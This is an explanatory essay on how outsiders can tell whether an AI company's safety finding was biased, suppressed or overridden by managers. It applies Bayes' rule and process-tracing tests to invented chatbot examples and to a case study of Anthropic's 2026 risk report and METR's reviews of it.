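# How to tell biased AI safety findings from overridden ones

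## What is the difference between a biased safety finding and an overridden one?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. In much of this research, people test whether they can get a model to deceive its user, give advice that would injure someone or explain how to build a weapon, and they count how often it complies. The companies that build the most capable models run many of these tests themselves, often shortly before a launch, when a bad result costs money.

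When a company calls a product safe and it turns out not to be, the safety finding may have been biased or overridden. If it was biased, the company's research favored a convenient answer, so nobody in charge had a proper warning. If it was overridden, the research was sound and managers were warned, but they launched the product anyway. Outsiders see much the same thing in both cases.

### Who does the research, and what they publish

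According to *Smokescreen*, Hiscott's 2025 essay on corporate influence over AI safety research, AI companies do a large fraction of that research themselves and have grown more secretive about their results since 2020. Hiscott also cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Those figures include anyone who received even one old grant, and they don't show that the money changed anyone's results. Governments and charitable foundations fund other work. A few outside groups also examine models from within the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first to do so at OpenAI.

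Most of what the public learns comes from two kinds of document. A system card is a report on a model's safety tests that the company publishes with the model. A risk report is a periodic argument about how dangerous the company's models are, and it sometimes has a fuller private version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary rulebook of the company that makes the Claude models, requires a risk report every three to six months, even if no new model has come out. The report must cover the test evidence and the protections in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. Anthropic chose the name "risk report" in a 2025 pilot to make clear that it was not claiming to have reached any predetermined level of safety.

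The public version may omit material for legal, commercial, security or privacy reasons. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed part of the February 2026 report, it had seen a version with five passages missing from the public one, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

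### One test, from question to launch

In an invented example, a company has built a chatbot and wants to know how often it gives medical advice that could seriously hurt someone. Company policy allows a launch if the rate is below 2%. Nobody knows yet that the chatbot gives dangerous advice 1% of the time in short conversations and 9% of the time in conversations that run for hours.

The team has to choose a question. If it asks only about short conversations, it will find 1% and the chatbot will pass, even though every number in the report is correct. This stage is easy to overlook because no data exist yet. In medicine, the review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* lists commercial interests among the factors that can shape a trial's question, comparison and outcomes before the first patient enrols.

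Even if the team includes long conversations, it has to choose how many. With 900 short conversations and 100 long ones, it should expect about 9 dangerous answers from each group, or 1.8% overall, and the chatbot passes. With 500 of each, it should expect about 5 from the short conversations and 45 from the long ones, or 5% overall, and the chatbot fails. If a tenth of real conversations are long, 1.8% is the right average. But a report that gives only that average omits the 9% rate in long conversations, so it understates the risk to people who talk to the chatbot for hours.

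*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes one such choice in a study of crowd-sourced fact-checking on Twitter. The study measured how much less people engaged with a misleading post after a correction was attached, and found a meaningful drop. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so measuring total sharing would have given a very different answer.

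Their other example concerns analysis. Meta's researchers accepted a benefit to users' well-being at a lenient statistical standard, a p-value below 0.1 (roughly, a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in ten). Studies of possible harms around the 2020 American election, which Meta ran with academics, used a stricter standard that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. One of them found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, so the study classed the effect as not significant, though it would have met the standard used for the benefit. The correction is good practice in a study with many outcomes, and I wouldn't fault anyone for using it. The problem is that possible harms were held to a stricter standard than the benefit was.

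In the write-up, the same 1.8% can appear under a heading about remaining dangers or in a sentence saying that the chatbot "rarely" errs. Researchers who study research call the flattering version spin, which *Meta-research matters* (Bero, 2018) describes as reporting that distorts the interpretation of results and makes findings look more favourable than they are.

A **biased finding** is a safety result or conclusion that the sponsor's interest has distorted, through the choice of question, method, analysis or wording. Bero defines bias more broadly, as any systematic deviation from the truth in results or inferences, whatever the cause. The narrower definition requires a sponsor's interest, but not a dishonest researcher. Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that a company can fund scientists whose honest methods already suit it, without interfering in their work.

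In a different version of the story, the team tests long conversations properly and puts the 9% in the first line of its draft. The head of product reads the draft, tells the team to stop the study until after the launch, and sends the safety committee only the figure for short conversations. This is a **suppressed finding**, meaning that someone withheld a result or stopped its study so that the public or the people who decide never saw it.

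In another version of the example, the 9% figure reaches the committee, which advises a delay. The chief executive reads the advice but launches on the planned date because a competitor is launching that week. The competitor's launch has no bearing on how often the chatbot hurts people. This is an **overridden finding**, a sound safety result that reached the decision-makers but was set aside for reasons that don't address it.

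Company rules leave room for an executive to override a safety finding without breaking procedure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), staff compile test results into a report for a Safety Advisory Group, which is appointed by the company's leadership and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can accept the remaining risk or decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) criticise this arrangement in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The framework does require sufficient safeguards for highly capable models, but the leadership decides what is sufficient. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated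 Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment.

A safety finding should ordinarily lead to the action it calls for. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the Astra model had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

In the last step, the invented company publicly announces that its chatbot has passed rigorous safety testing. It could make that statement after any of the three failures. The failures differ in who knew better, and an outsider has to infer that from evidence that is more probable under one failure than under another (the ratio of the two probabilities is called a likelihood ratio).

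### Why suppression is awkward to class

Suppression misleads readers of the published record just as bias does. The record includes the 1% figure but not the 9% figure, so anyone who adds up the available studies will get the wrong answer. Bero therefore counts the failure to publish whole studies as a bias in a body of research.

A company may know things internally that the public does not. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that in the late 1970s ExxonMobil produced compelling evidence of climate change, including remarkably accurate predictions of the rise in temperature, and did not disclose it. Because the science was sound but withheld, the case is much closer to an override than to a biased finding.

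Whether a suppressed finding was also overridden depends on who knew about it. If the head of product hid the 9% from the chief executive, the chief executive didn't override it. If the chief executive saw it, launched anyway to meet the date and then hid the study, the finding was both overridden and suppressed. A stopped study is harder to classify, because there may be no finished result for anyone to have known. Plaintiffs suing Meta accuse it of stopping a study called Project Mercury. It seems best to keep suppression as a separate category and to ask in each case how senior the people who knew the result were.

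### What else could explain it

An unsafe launch does not prove that a safety finding was biased or overridden, because the researchers may simply have made a mistake. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out makes a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, and said that its internal report had disclosed the gaps. The error favoured the company, as a bias would, but the same oversight by a team with nothing to gain would have skewed the results in the same direction, so the direction of an error is weak evidence about its cause.

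Competent people may also disagree about the risk. One doctor may call a chatbot answer dangerous while another calls it merely clumsy, and the share of answers rated dangerous can fall from 9% to 4% as a result. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. In February 2026, the company wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. When the evidence leaves this much to judgement, a manager who sides with the less worried experts has not obviously overridden the others.

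An overridden finding is hardest to distinguish from a reasonable decision to accept a known risk, since every product carries some risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says that the company documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. The difference is whether the reason for going ahead addresses the finding. A chief executive who caps the length of conversations, has the team repeat the test and launches at 1.5% has addressed it. An argument that users would otherwise get worse advice elsewhere might also address it, if there is evidence for it.

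Competitive pressure can be hard to distinguish from an argument about risk. A rival's launch on Tuesday doesn't answer a safety finding. If the rival's weaker product already exposes the same people to the same danger, a company can at least argue that its own product adds little risk. A manager who is really worried about the launch date could easily write down that argument instead. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allow for it, with conditions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards on such grounds only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it says so publicly, and if it stays more protective than the other developer. When the argument plays a major role, Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

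Both failures can occur in one launch. The team pools its results and reports 5% when it should have drawn attention to the 9%, and the chief executive reads 5%, which is still well over the limit, and launches anyway. Proof that one party failed doesn't show that the other acted properly. Each failure may even make the other more likely, since researchers who expect to be ignored have less reason to argue over a report's wording.

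### Bias toward alarm

A company can have an interest in alarming people about AI as well as in reassuring them. Hiscott mentions a cynical reading of AI executives' warnings, in which they stress or overstate the dangers to present themselves as the only people able to deal with them, and so gain influence over their own regulation. An established firm may also welcome strict rules, such as licences, that keep new competitors out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe this classic theory in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, but most of the experts they interviewed worried instead that rules would be too weak or absent.

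Sponsors other than companies can also bias a finding. A campaign group that depends on donations from worried people benefits from a high number. It could test the chatbot with trick questions that no patient would ask, get 30%, and publish that as the rate at which the chatbot endangers its users. That finding would be biased in the sense above, so a manager who set it aside would not be overriding a sound result.

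### Why the diagnosis matters

Suppose a university laboratory repeats the invented test with enough long conversations and publishes the 9%. If the company's own finding was biased, the new result corrects it, and the chief executive, who had read 1.8%, learns something that might change the decision. If the finding was suppressed, the public learns what some people in the company already knew. If the finding was overridden, the chief executive had already read 9% and launched anyway, so the laboratory has told them nothing new. Its paper may embarrass the company and draw the attention of customers or courts, but it does not oblige the chief executive to act on a number they have already ignored.

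## How much can one piece of evidence tell an outsider?

An outsider can't tell from the university laboratory's 9% whether the chief executive had read 1.8% or 9% before the launch. Suppose a newspaper then publishes a memo in which the company's safety team asked for a delay. The memo makes it more likely that the finding was overridden, but how much more likely depends on how often such a memo would come to light if nobody had overridden anything.

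### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how far a new observation should shift a belief. For two competing explanations, its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a finding is equally likely to have been overridden or biased, so the odds are 1 to 1. They judge that a memo asking for delay would come to light for 40% of overridden findings and 5% of biased ones. The ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, so if such a memo does appear, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of an override. That is a probability of 89% if there are no other possibilities.

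A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however bad the evidence makes the company look. Say a spokesperson called the chatbot "rigorously tested" and then refused to take questions. If the probability of this is 0.7 at a company with a biased finding, 0.7 at a company that overrode a sound one, and 0.2 at a company that did nothing wrong, the spokesperson's conduct is a fair reason to suspect that something went wrong, but not to suspect one failure more than the other.

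How much a piece of evidence shows also depends on which explanations are being compared. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give the example of a murder suspect whose glove is found at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. They therefore advise against comparing an explanation with its bare denial. For example, there is no clear way to judge how likely a memo would be without an override until someone specifies what happened instead.

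They also prefer explanations that exclude one another, and show how to rewrite ones that overlap. A president who breaks a campaign promise may want to serve the voters, to get rich, or both, so they list "both" separately and split it into three explanations according to which motive dominates. A safety finding can likewise be both biased and overridden, so that combination needs its own place on the list.

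### Four tests for a single case

To explain a particular war or election, political scientists often use process tracing, which means searching the case itself for evidence that favours one explanation over its rivals. Van Evera described four tests for such evidence in the 1990s, and Bennett later refined them. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out how passing or failing each test affects an explanation, and illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about a missing racehorse and its dead trainer. The probabilities below are invented.

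A **straw in the wind** is evidence that shifts the odds slightly, whether it is present or absent. For example, the head of safety might leave a month after the launch and give no reason. People leave jobs for many reasons, so the probability of such a departure might be 0.15 after an override and 0.10 after a biased finding, a ratio of 1.5.

An explanation that fails a **hoop test** is ruled out, but passing adds little support. For example, an outsider can check whether the safety team's report reached the chief executive before the launch. If it arrived a week after the launch, the chief executive could not have overridden it. If it arrived in time, that is only weak evidence of an override, because the report arrives in time at most launches, including those where it was biased. If the probability of arriving in time is 1 under an override and 0.8 under bias, the likelihood ratio is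 only 1.25 in favor of an override.

With a **smoking gun**, the asymmetry is reversed, so finding the evidence matters much more than not finding it. Imagine an email, sent before testing began, in which a product manager tells the team to leave out long conversations because the chatbot will fail them. Hardly anyone at an honestly run company would write that. If such an email comes to light in 5% of cases of bias and 0.05% of other cases, finding it gives a ratio of 100 in favour of bias. Not finding it gives a ratio of 0.95, which is almost no evidence against bias, because most bias needs no such instruction.

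A **doubly decisive** test confirms an explanation that passes it and eliminates one that fails. For example, an investigator might obtain the raw test results, the report the chief executive read and honest minutes of the launch meeting. If the results and the report both show 9%, and the minutes record a rival's launch as the only reason for going ahead, the chief executive overrode a sound finding. If the team's own report gives 1% but its data show 9%, the chief executive had no sound warning to override.

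Outsiders rarely get a record that complete. Collier notes that several weaker tests together can sometimes be just as conclusive. Holmes rules out two suspects with hoop tests, then relies on four lesser clues to conclude that the horse kicked its trainer to death. This kind of elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete. For an unsafe launch, the possible explanations have to include an honest mistake and a reasonable decision to accept a known risk.

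More recently, Wang (2026) proposed in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* that we look in the details of the outcome for traces that a suspected cause should have left. For instance, if fear of a competitor drove the launch, we might expect the company to have moved its date when the competitor moved its own.

The same clue can be strong or weak evidence, depending on what the reader already knows. In Collier's example, the dead trainer was carrying a surgical knife. The knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if carrying one is extraordinary, but a straw in the wind if it is only a little odd. Likewise, a safety team's memo requesting a delay is much weaker evidence if the team requests a delay before every launch.

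Fairfield and Charman would drop the four names because evidence supports an explanation by degrees, with no natural line between one kind of test and the next. They mention a published example of a smoking gun in which the two probabilities are 0.20 and 0.05, a ratio of only 4, which they consider too weak for the name. They prefer to measure evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibels, and the memo's ratio of 8 is about 9. They suggest treating evidence as decisive at roughly 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000. The names are still useful as a reminder to ask, before looking for the evidence, what not finding it would mean.

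### An invented example with four explanations

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company has launched a chatbot that turned out to be dangerous. The example leaves out suppression to keep the list of possibilities short, so the company published whatever its safety team found. Before seeing any evidence, an outsider assigns a probability of 0.20 to the finding being only biased, 0.20 to it being only overridden, 0.10 to both and 0.50 to neither.

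The team's memo asking for a delay then leaks. A team with a sound and alarming result will often ask for a delay, so the outsider puts the probability of the leaked memo at 0.40 if the finding was only overridden. A team with a biased result has less to be alarmed about, so the probability is 0.20 if the finding was both biased and overridden, and 0.05 if it was only biased. It is also 0.05 if the finding was neither, since a team can ask for a delay and get a good answer.

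| Explanation | Before | Probability of the memo | Product | After the memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased only | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 7% |
| Overridden only | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 59% |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 15% |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 19% |

The products add up to 0.135, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. The probability of "biased only" falls from 20% to 7% because the memo, though a biased team could have written it, is much more likely if there was an override.

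Next, an outside laboratory tests the chatbot and gets a materially worse result than the company did. The outsider puts the probability of a gap like this at 0.60 if the company's finding was biased and 0.15 if it wasn't. Both figures stay the same whether or not the chief executive also ignored a warning.

| Explanation | Product so far | Probability of the outside result | New product | After both observations |
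|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased only | 0.010 | 0.60 | 0.00600 | 18% |
| Overridden only | 0.080 | 0.15 | 0.01200 | 36% |
| Both | 0.020 | 0.60 | 0.01200 | 36% |
| Neither | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.00375 | 11% |

The new total is 0.03375, and the percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. The outside result raises "both" from 15% to 36% and "biased only" from 7% to 18%. The probability that the finding was biased, with or without an override, therefore rises from 22% to 53%, but the probability that there was an override, with or without bias, falls only slightly, from 74% to 71%.

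Someone who considered only two explanations, bias or override, would have read the laboratory's result as evidence in the chief executive's favour and lowered their odds on an override from 8:1 to 2:1. They would have done so only because they assumed that a biased team and a reckless executive can't work at the same company.

The multiplication assumes that, under any given explanation, the leak of the memo makes the laboratory's result neither more nor less probable. The assumption would fail if the laboratory had read the memo and chosen to test the setting that worried the safety team. It might then get a worse figure than the company's average even if the company's finding was sound. If that raises the two probabilities of 0.15 to 0.40, the overall probability of bias is 30% instead of 53%.

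Nobody can look these numbers up for a real company. Fairfield and Charman warn that assigning probabilities to this kind of evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness, and they suggest trying several starting probabilities or publishing only the ratios. Suppose a more trusting outsider starts with 0.80 for "neither" and shrinks the other three in proportion. "Neither" ends at 33% instead of 11%, but "overridden only" and "both" are still equally likely, and each is twice as likely as "biased only". People who disagree about how often AI companies misbehave can therefore agree about which kind of misbehaviour the evidence favours, if they accept the same ratios.

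### Several reports from one source

Suppose three newspapers describe the memo, and all three rely on the same former employee. A reader who treats the reports as independent will multiply 8 by 8 by 8 and get a ratio of 512. If the second and third reporters only talked to that employee, the ratio is still about 8.

People easily mistake several reports from one source for independent evidence. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave American adults invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, the first group was 15 points more confident than the third that the economy would keep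 improving, and the second group was 13 points more confident than the third. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant.

Readers may have a sensible reason for that, since an expert chosen by four journalists could be unusually good. To test this, Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with student essays about a Swedish tax policy, whose writers lacked the expertise to check their sources. The gains were 12 points with separate sources and 11 with a shared one. Inattention doesn't explain the error either, because readers were good at identifying the sources they had seen. It persisted even right after people had said that independent sources were more believable.

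In experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) also found that many people double-count correlated reports, so their beliefs swing too far when a story is retold. They found large differences between people and traced much of the problem to the complexity of the task.

The remedy in probability theory is to ask how likely the second report is given both the explanation and the first report. Fairfield and Charman imagine a researcher who interviews an informant in December and then discovers a newspaper article from May with the same story. The informant may have read the article, so finding it adds less than an independent account would, even though the interview can't have influenced the article. They say it is good practice to look for different kinds of source, but that researchers still need to consider how two reports might be connected.

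They also recommend treating testimony as the fact that a particular person made a statement. A former researcher's statement that the team warned management is different evidence from a dated copy of the warning. A researcher who was overridden has good reason to say this, but so does one whose own test missed the danger, since it shifts blame to management. If the probability of the statement is 0.5 after an override and 0.2 after a missed danger, its ratio is 2.5, well below the memo's 8.

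### People choose what outsiders see

Most evidence about a company reaches outsiders because someone decided to release it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave facts out. They point out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If buyers ignore this selection, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can lead them to any conclusion.

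The buyer needs to consider what the arguer would have said if the box were empty. In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky added that the buyer should become more confident while the arguer keeps producing points and less confident when the arguer stops, because the buyer then knows there are no more to come.

In another invented case, a lawyer suing an AI company reads 10,000 internal emails and quotes three that sound alarming. Out of context, one email in 1,000 might sound alarming at a careful company, and one in 100 at a careless one. The lawyer would have about 10 to choose from at the careful company and about 100 at the careless one, so three quotations would be about equally likely from either. The ratio of those likelihoods is close to 1, even though every quotation is accurate. Forty such emails would point towards the careless company, because the careful one would have only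 about 10. A company that ran thirty tests and publicised the three most flattering would be selecting evidence in the same way, but in its own favour.

Overrides may also be overrepresented among the cases that the public hears about. After an override, somebody inside the company knows that they gave a warning, probably has it in writing and may be angry enough to leak it. With a biased finding, there may be no warning to leak and nobody who realises that anything was wrong.

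For this reason, the probabilities in the invented example have to cover every step by which the memo reached the outsider. The 0.40 for "overridden only" might combine an 80% chance that the team wrote such a memo with a 50% chance that somebody leaked it. A leak rate of 50% is probably far too high. If leaks were ten times rarer under every explanation, the four probabilities would be 0.005, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.005, but the ratios between them would be the same, and so would every percentage after the memo.

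### When nothing turns up

An outsider learns much less from seeing no memo when leaks are rarer. With the original numbers, the probability of seeing no memo is 0.60 if the finding was only overridden and 0.95 if it was only biased, so seeing none lowers the probability of "overridden only" from 20% to 14%. If leaks are ten times rarer, the probabilities of seeing no memo are 0.96 and 0.995, and "overridden only" stays just below 20%, because the outsider would probably have seen no memo in either case.

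Logic textbooks often list the argument from missing evidence as a fallacy. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) defends some versions of it as legitimate and says the textbook examples are merely weak. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) contrasts two cases. The lack of evidence against a teapot orbiting the Sun is uninformative, because nobody would have such evidence whether or not the teapot existed. When someone accused of an affair says nothing, the silence is informative, because most faithful partners would deny it.

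Young and colleagues explain a person's silence by what they want others to believe, what they know and how much lying would harm them. Someone who wants to deny a charge but knows it is true may keep quiet if lying carries a penalty. They tested this on 325 people in Britain, using dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Readers drew stronger conclusions from the silence when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than from a journalist in the street. Their model's predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers across the eight dialogues.

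On this reasoning, an AI company's failure to deny a report is stronger evidence that the report is true if the person asked would know the answer and would face a penalty for lying. An unanswered email to the press office is weaker evidence, and it is no evidence at all if the company never comments on internal matters.

Documents can also be missing because people chose not to create them. Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, advise researchers to work out how the people they study decide whether to leave traces of their actions and motives. If a company's lawyers told executives to discuss launch risks only by telephone, an outsider should expect to find no written override whether or not one took place. The missing record doesn't make an override more likely, but it does make the question harder to settle. TASO's *Process tracing*,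 a briefing for education researchers, distinguishes evidence that contradicts an explanation from unavailable evidence, which limits how confident anyone can be that the explanation is right.

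## What does a gap between a technical report and public claims show?

An outsider without a leaked memo can still compare what a company has published in different places. Suppose the invented company reports the 9% rate of dangerous answers in long conversations in its system card, but promises on its launch page that users can trust its medical advice. The researchers evidently found and recorded the danger, so their test probably wasn't biased. It is harder to tell from the launch page what the managers did with the warning.

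### Three kinds of gap

If a company's internal report includes the 9% figure and its public report gives only the 1.8% average, somebody suppressed the alarming part of a sound finding. The two reports alone don't show whether anyone also overrode the finding.

A published report may also conflict with the company's advertising or its executives' statements. A frank system card alongside reassuring publicity suggests sound research, but most companies' publicity is reassuring whatever their tests show. Suppose this combination appears after 60% of overridden findings, 10% of biased ones and 50% of launches where nothing went wrong. It then favours an override over bias by 6 to 1, but an override over a launch where nothing went wrong by only 1.2 to 1. The combination can therefore help to identify which failure occurred if there are other reasons to think one did, but it is poor evidence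 that anything went wrong.

A report's conclusion may not follow from its own results. If the invented system card has a table with the 9% in it and a summary that calls the risk very low, the summary misinterprets a sound measurement, which suggests a biased finding. But an executive may have rewritten the summary after the researchers finished it, overriding their sound warning in a way that looks like bias from outside.

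A technical report that agrees with the public claims can be a worse sign than one that contradicts them. If both call a chatbot safe after only 40 short conversations, the managers had no real warning to ignore. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in 1% of conversations would get through 40 of them without giving one about two times in three. Bias would explain such a small test, but so would the team having only one afternoon to run it.

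### One sentence in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Outsiders can rarely compare a private report with its public version. In 2026 they partly could, because Anthropic showed METR both versions of its August risk report. The disputed passage was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic has warned investors that as its Claude models speed up its work, people may struggle to understand and control parts of that work. Its policy therefore includes an early-warning threshold for the pace of progress.

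According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even further. A model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but Anthropic doesn't think its newest model is close to that.

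A doubling in this sense is different from staff working twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, employees guessed on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

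The report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

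In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. These views are compatible because a warning should come before the danger. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

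On the same day, METR published a longer study of Anthropic's pace in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

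The estimate depends a lot on how one analyses the data. Under one set of assumptions, a score combining many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The uncertainty was too large for anyone writing in August to treat the difference between 1.97 and 2 as a measured fact.

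According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers can't check that evidence for themselves. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could still say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions.

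Anthropic's own position then shifted within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in its prospectus of October 26 it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it might imminently meet the threshold. On November 9 it wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

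### Bias, caution or secrecy?

If the wish for a convenient answer had shaped the research, the private report should have been as reassuring as the public one. It was less reassuring, so Anthropic's leaders had a fair account of the uncertainty. The public wording, "Not yet by a factor of 2", was true of the central estimate, and even of METR's 1.97. But a reader couldn't tell from it whether the estimate was 1.3 or 1.97, and the difference mattered because the threshold was 2. If the company's interest led someone to drop the qualification, the published finding was slightly biased in its wording.

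An honest, cautious author could also have written the sentence. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low. It was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, and the policy counts only a doubling that AI has plausibly helped cause. But cautious authors usually add qualifications, and the public version left one out. That omission seems somewhat more likely from an author who wanted to reassure readers than from one who wanted to avoid overclaiming.

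It is hard to say whether a higher or lower figure would have suited Anthropic better. A higher one would have brought the company closer to the safety measures that its policy attaches to the threshold. But companies also like to boast about fast research, and Anthropic filed to sell shares ten weeks later. Anthropic also didn't hide the general trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), found METR's result unsurprising, partly because Anthropic had already published estimates of at least 1.5 in one system card and about 1.7 in another.

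Commercial secrecy explains the redactions in METR's longer study much better than it explains the August sentence. The details METR could not describe include estimates of progress in algorithms and what was holding research back, which a rival might well use. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. A rival would learn very little about how to build a model from the admission that Anthropic's speed-up might exceed 2.

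Anthropic had given similar reasons for earlier redactions. From its 2025 pilot report, it removed text that might help people misuse AI, and commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify publication. It showed the removed text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. They reviewed the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions, a topic on which a critical review might embarrass the company but would contain fewer trade secrets.

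Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review of the August report, but it let METR publish the 1.97 figure and the private sentence. This is the strongest evidence against a cover-up, because a company determined to hide the discrepancy would have removed them.

Other parts of the episode are harder to assess. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic had no finding to suppress, but nobody outside the company has answered the question. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work.

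There is little sign that Anthropic's leaders overrode a sound finding that the company had crossed the threshold or that its models were dangerous. Most of the people who had seen the evidence leaned against the view that it had crossed the threshold, and agreed that the risk was low. A stronger criticism concerns the word "expect" in the policy. Given a central estimate just under 2 and a rising trend, one might have expected Anthropic to foresee a doubling in August, but its public sentence covered only the speed-up so far. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's November 10 statement rests on forecasts, but Anthropic redacted material including forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore know that it changed its position but can't judge whether it should have done so earlier.

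### Public statements and the ExxonMobil record

News coverage, rather than the company, causes some of the difference between a report and what the public hears. The news agency AP (2026) summed up METR's study as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks. To learn about the company from such a difference, an outsider has to compare the report with the company's own statements.

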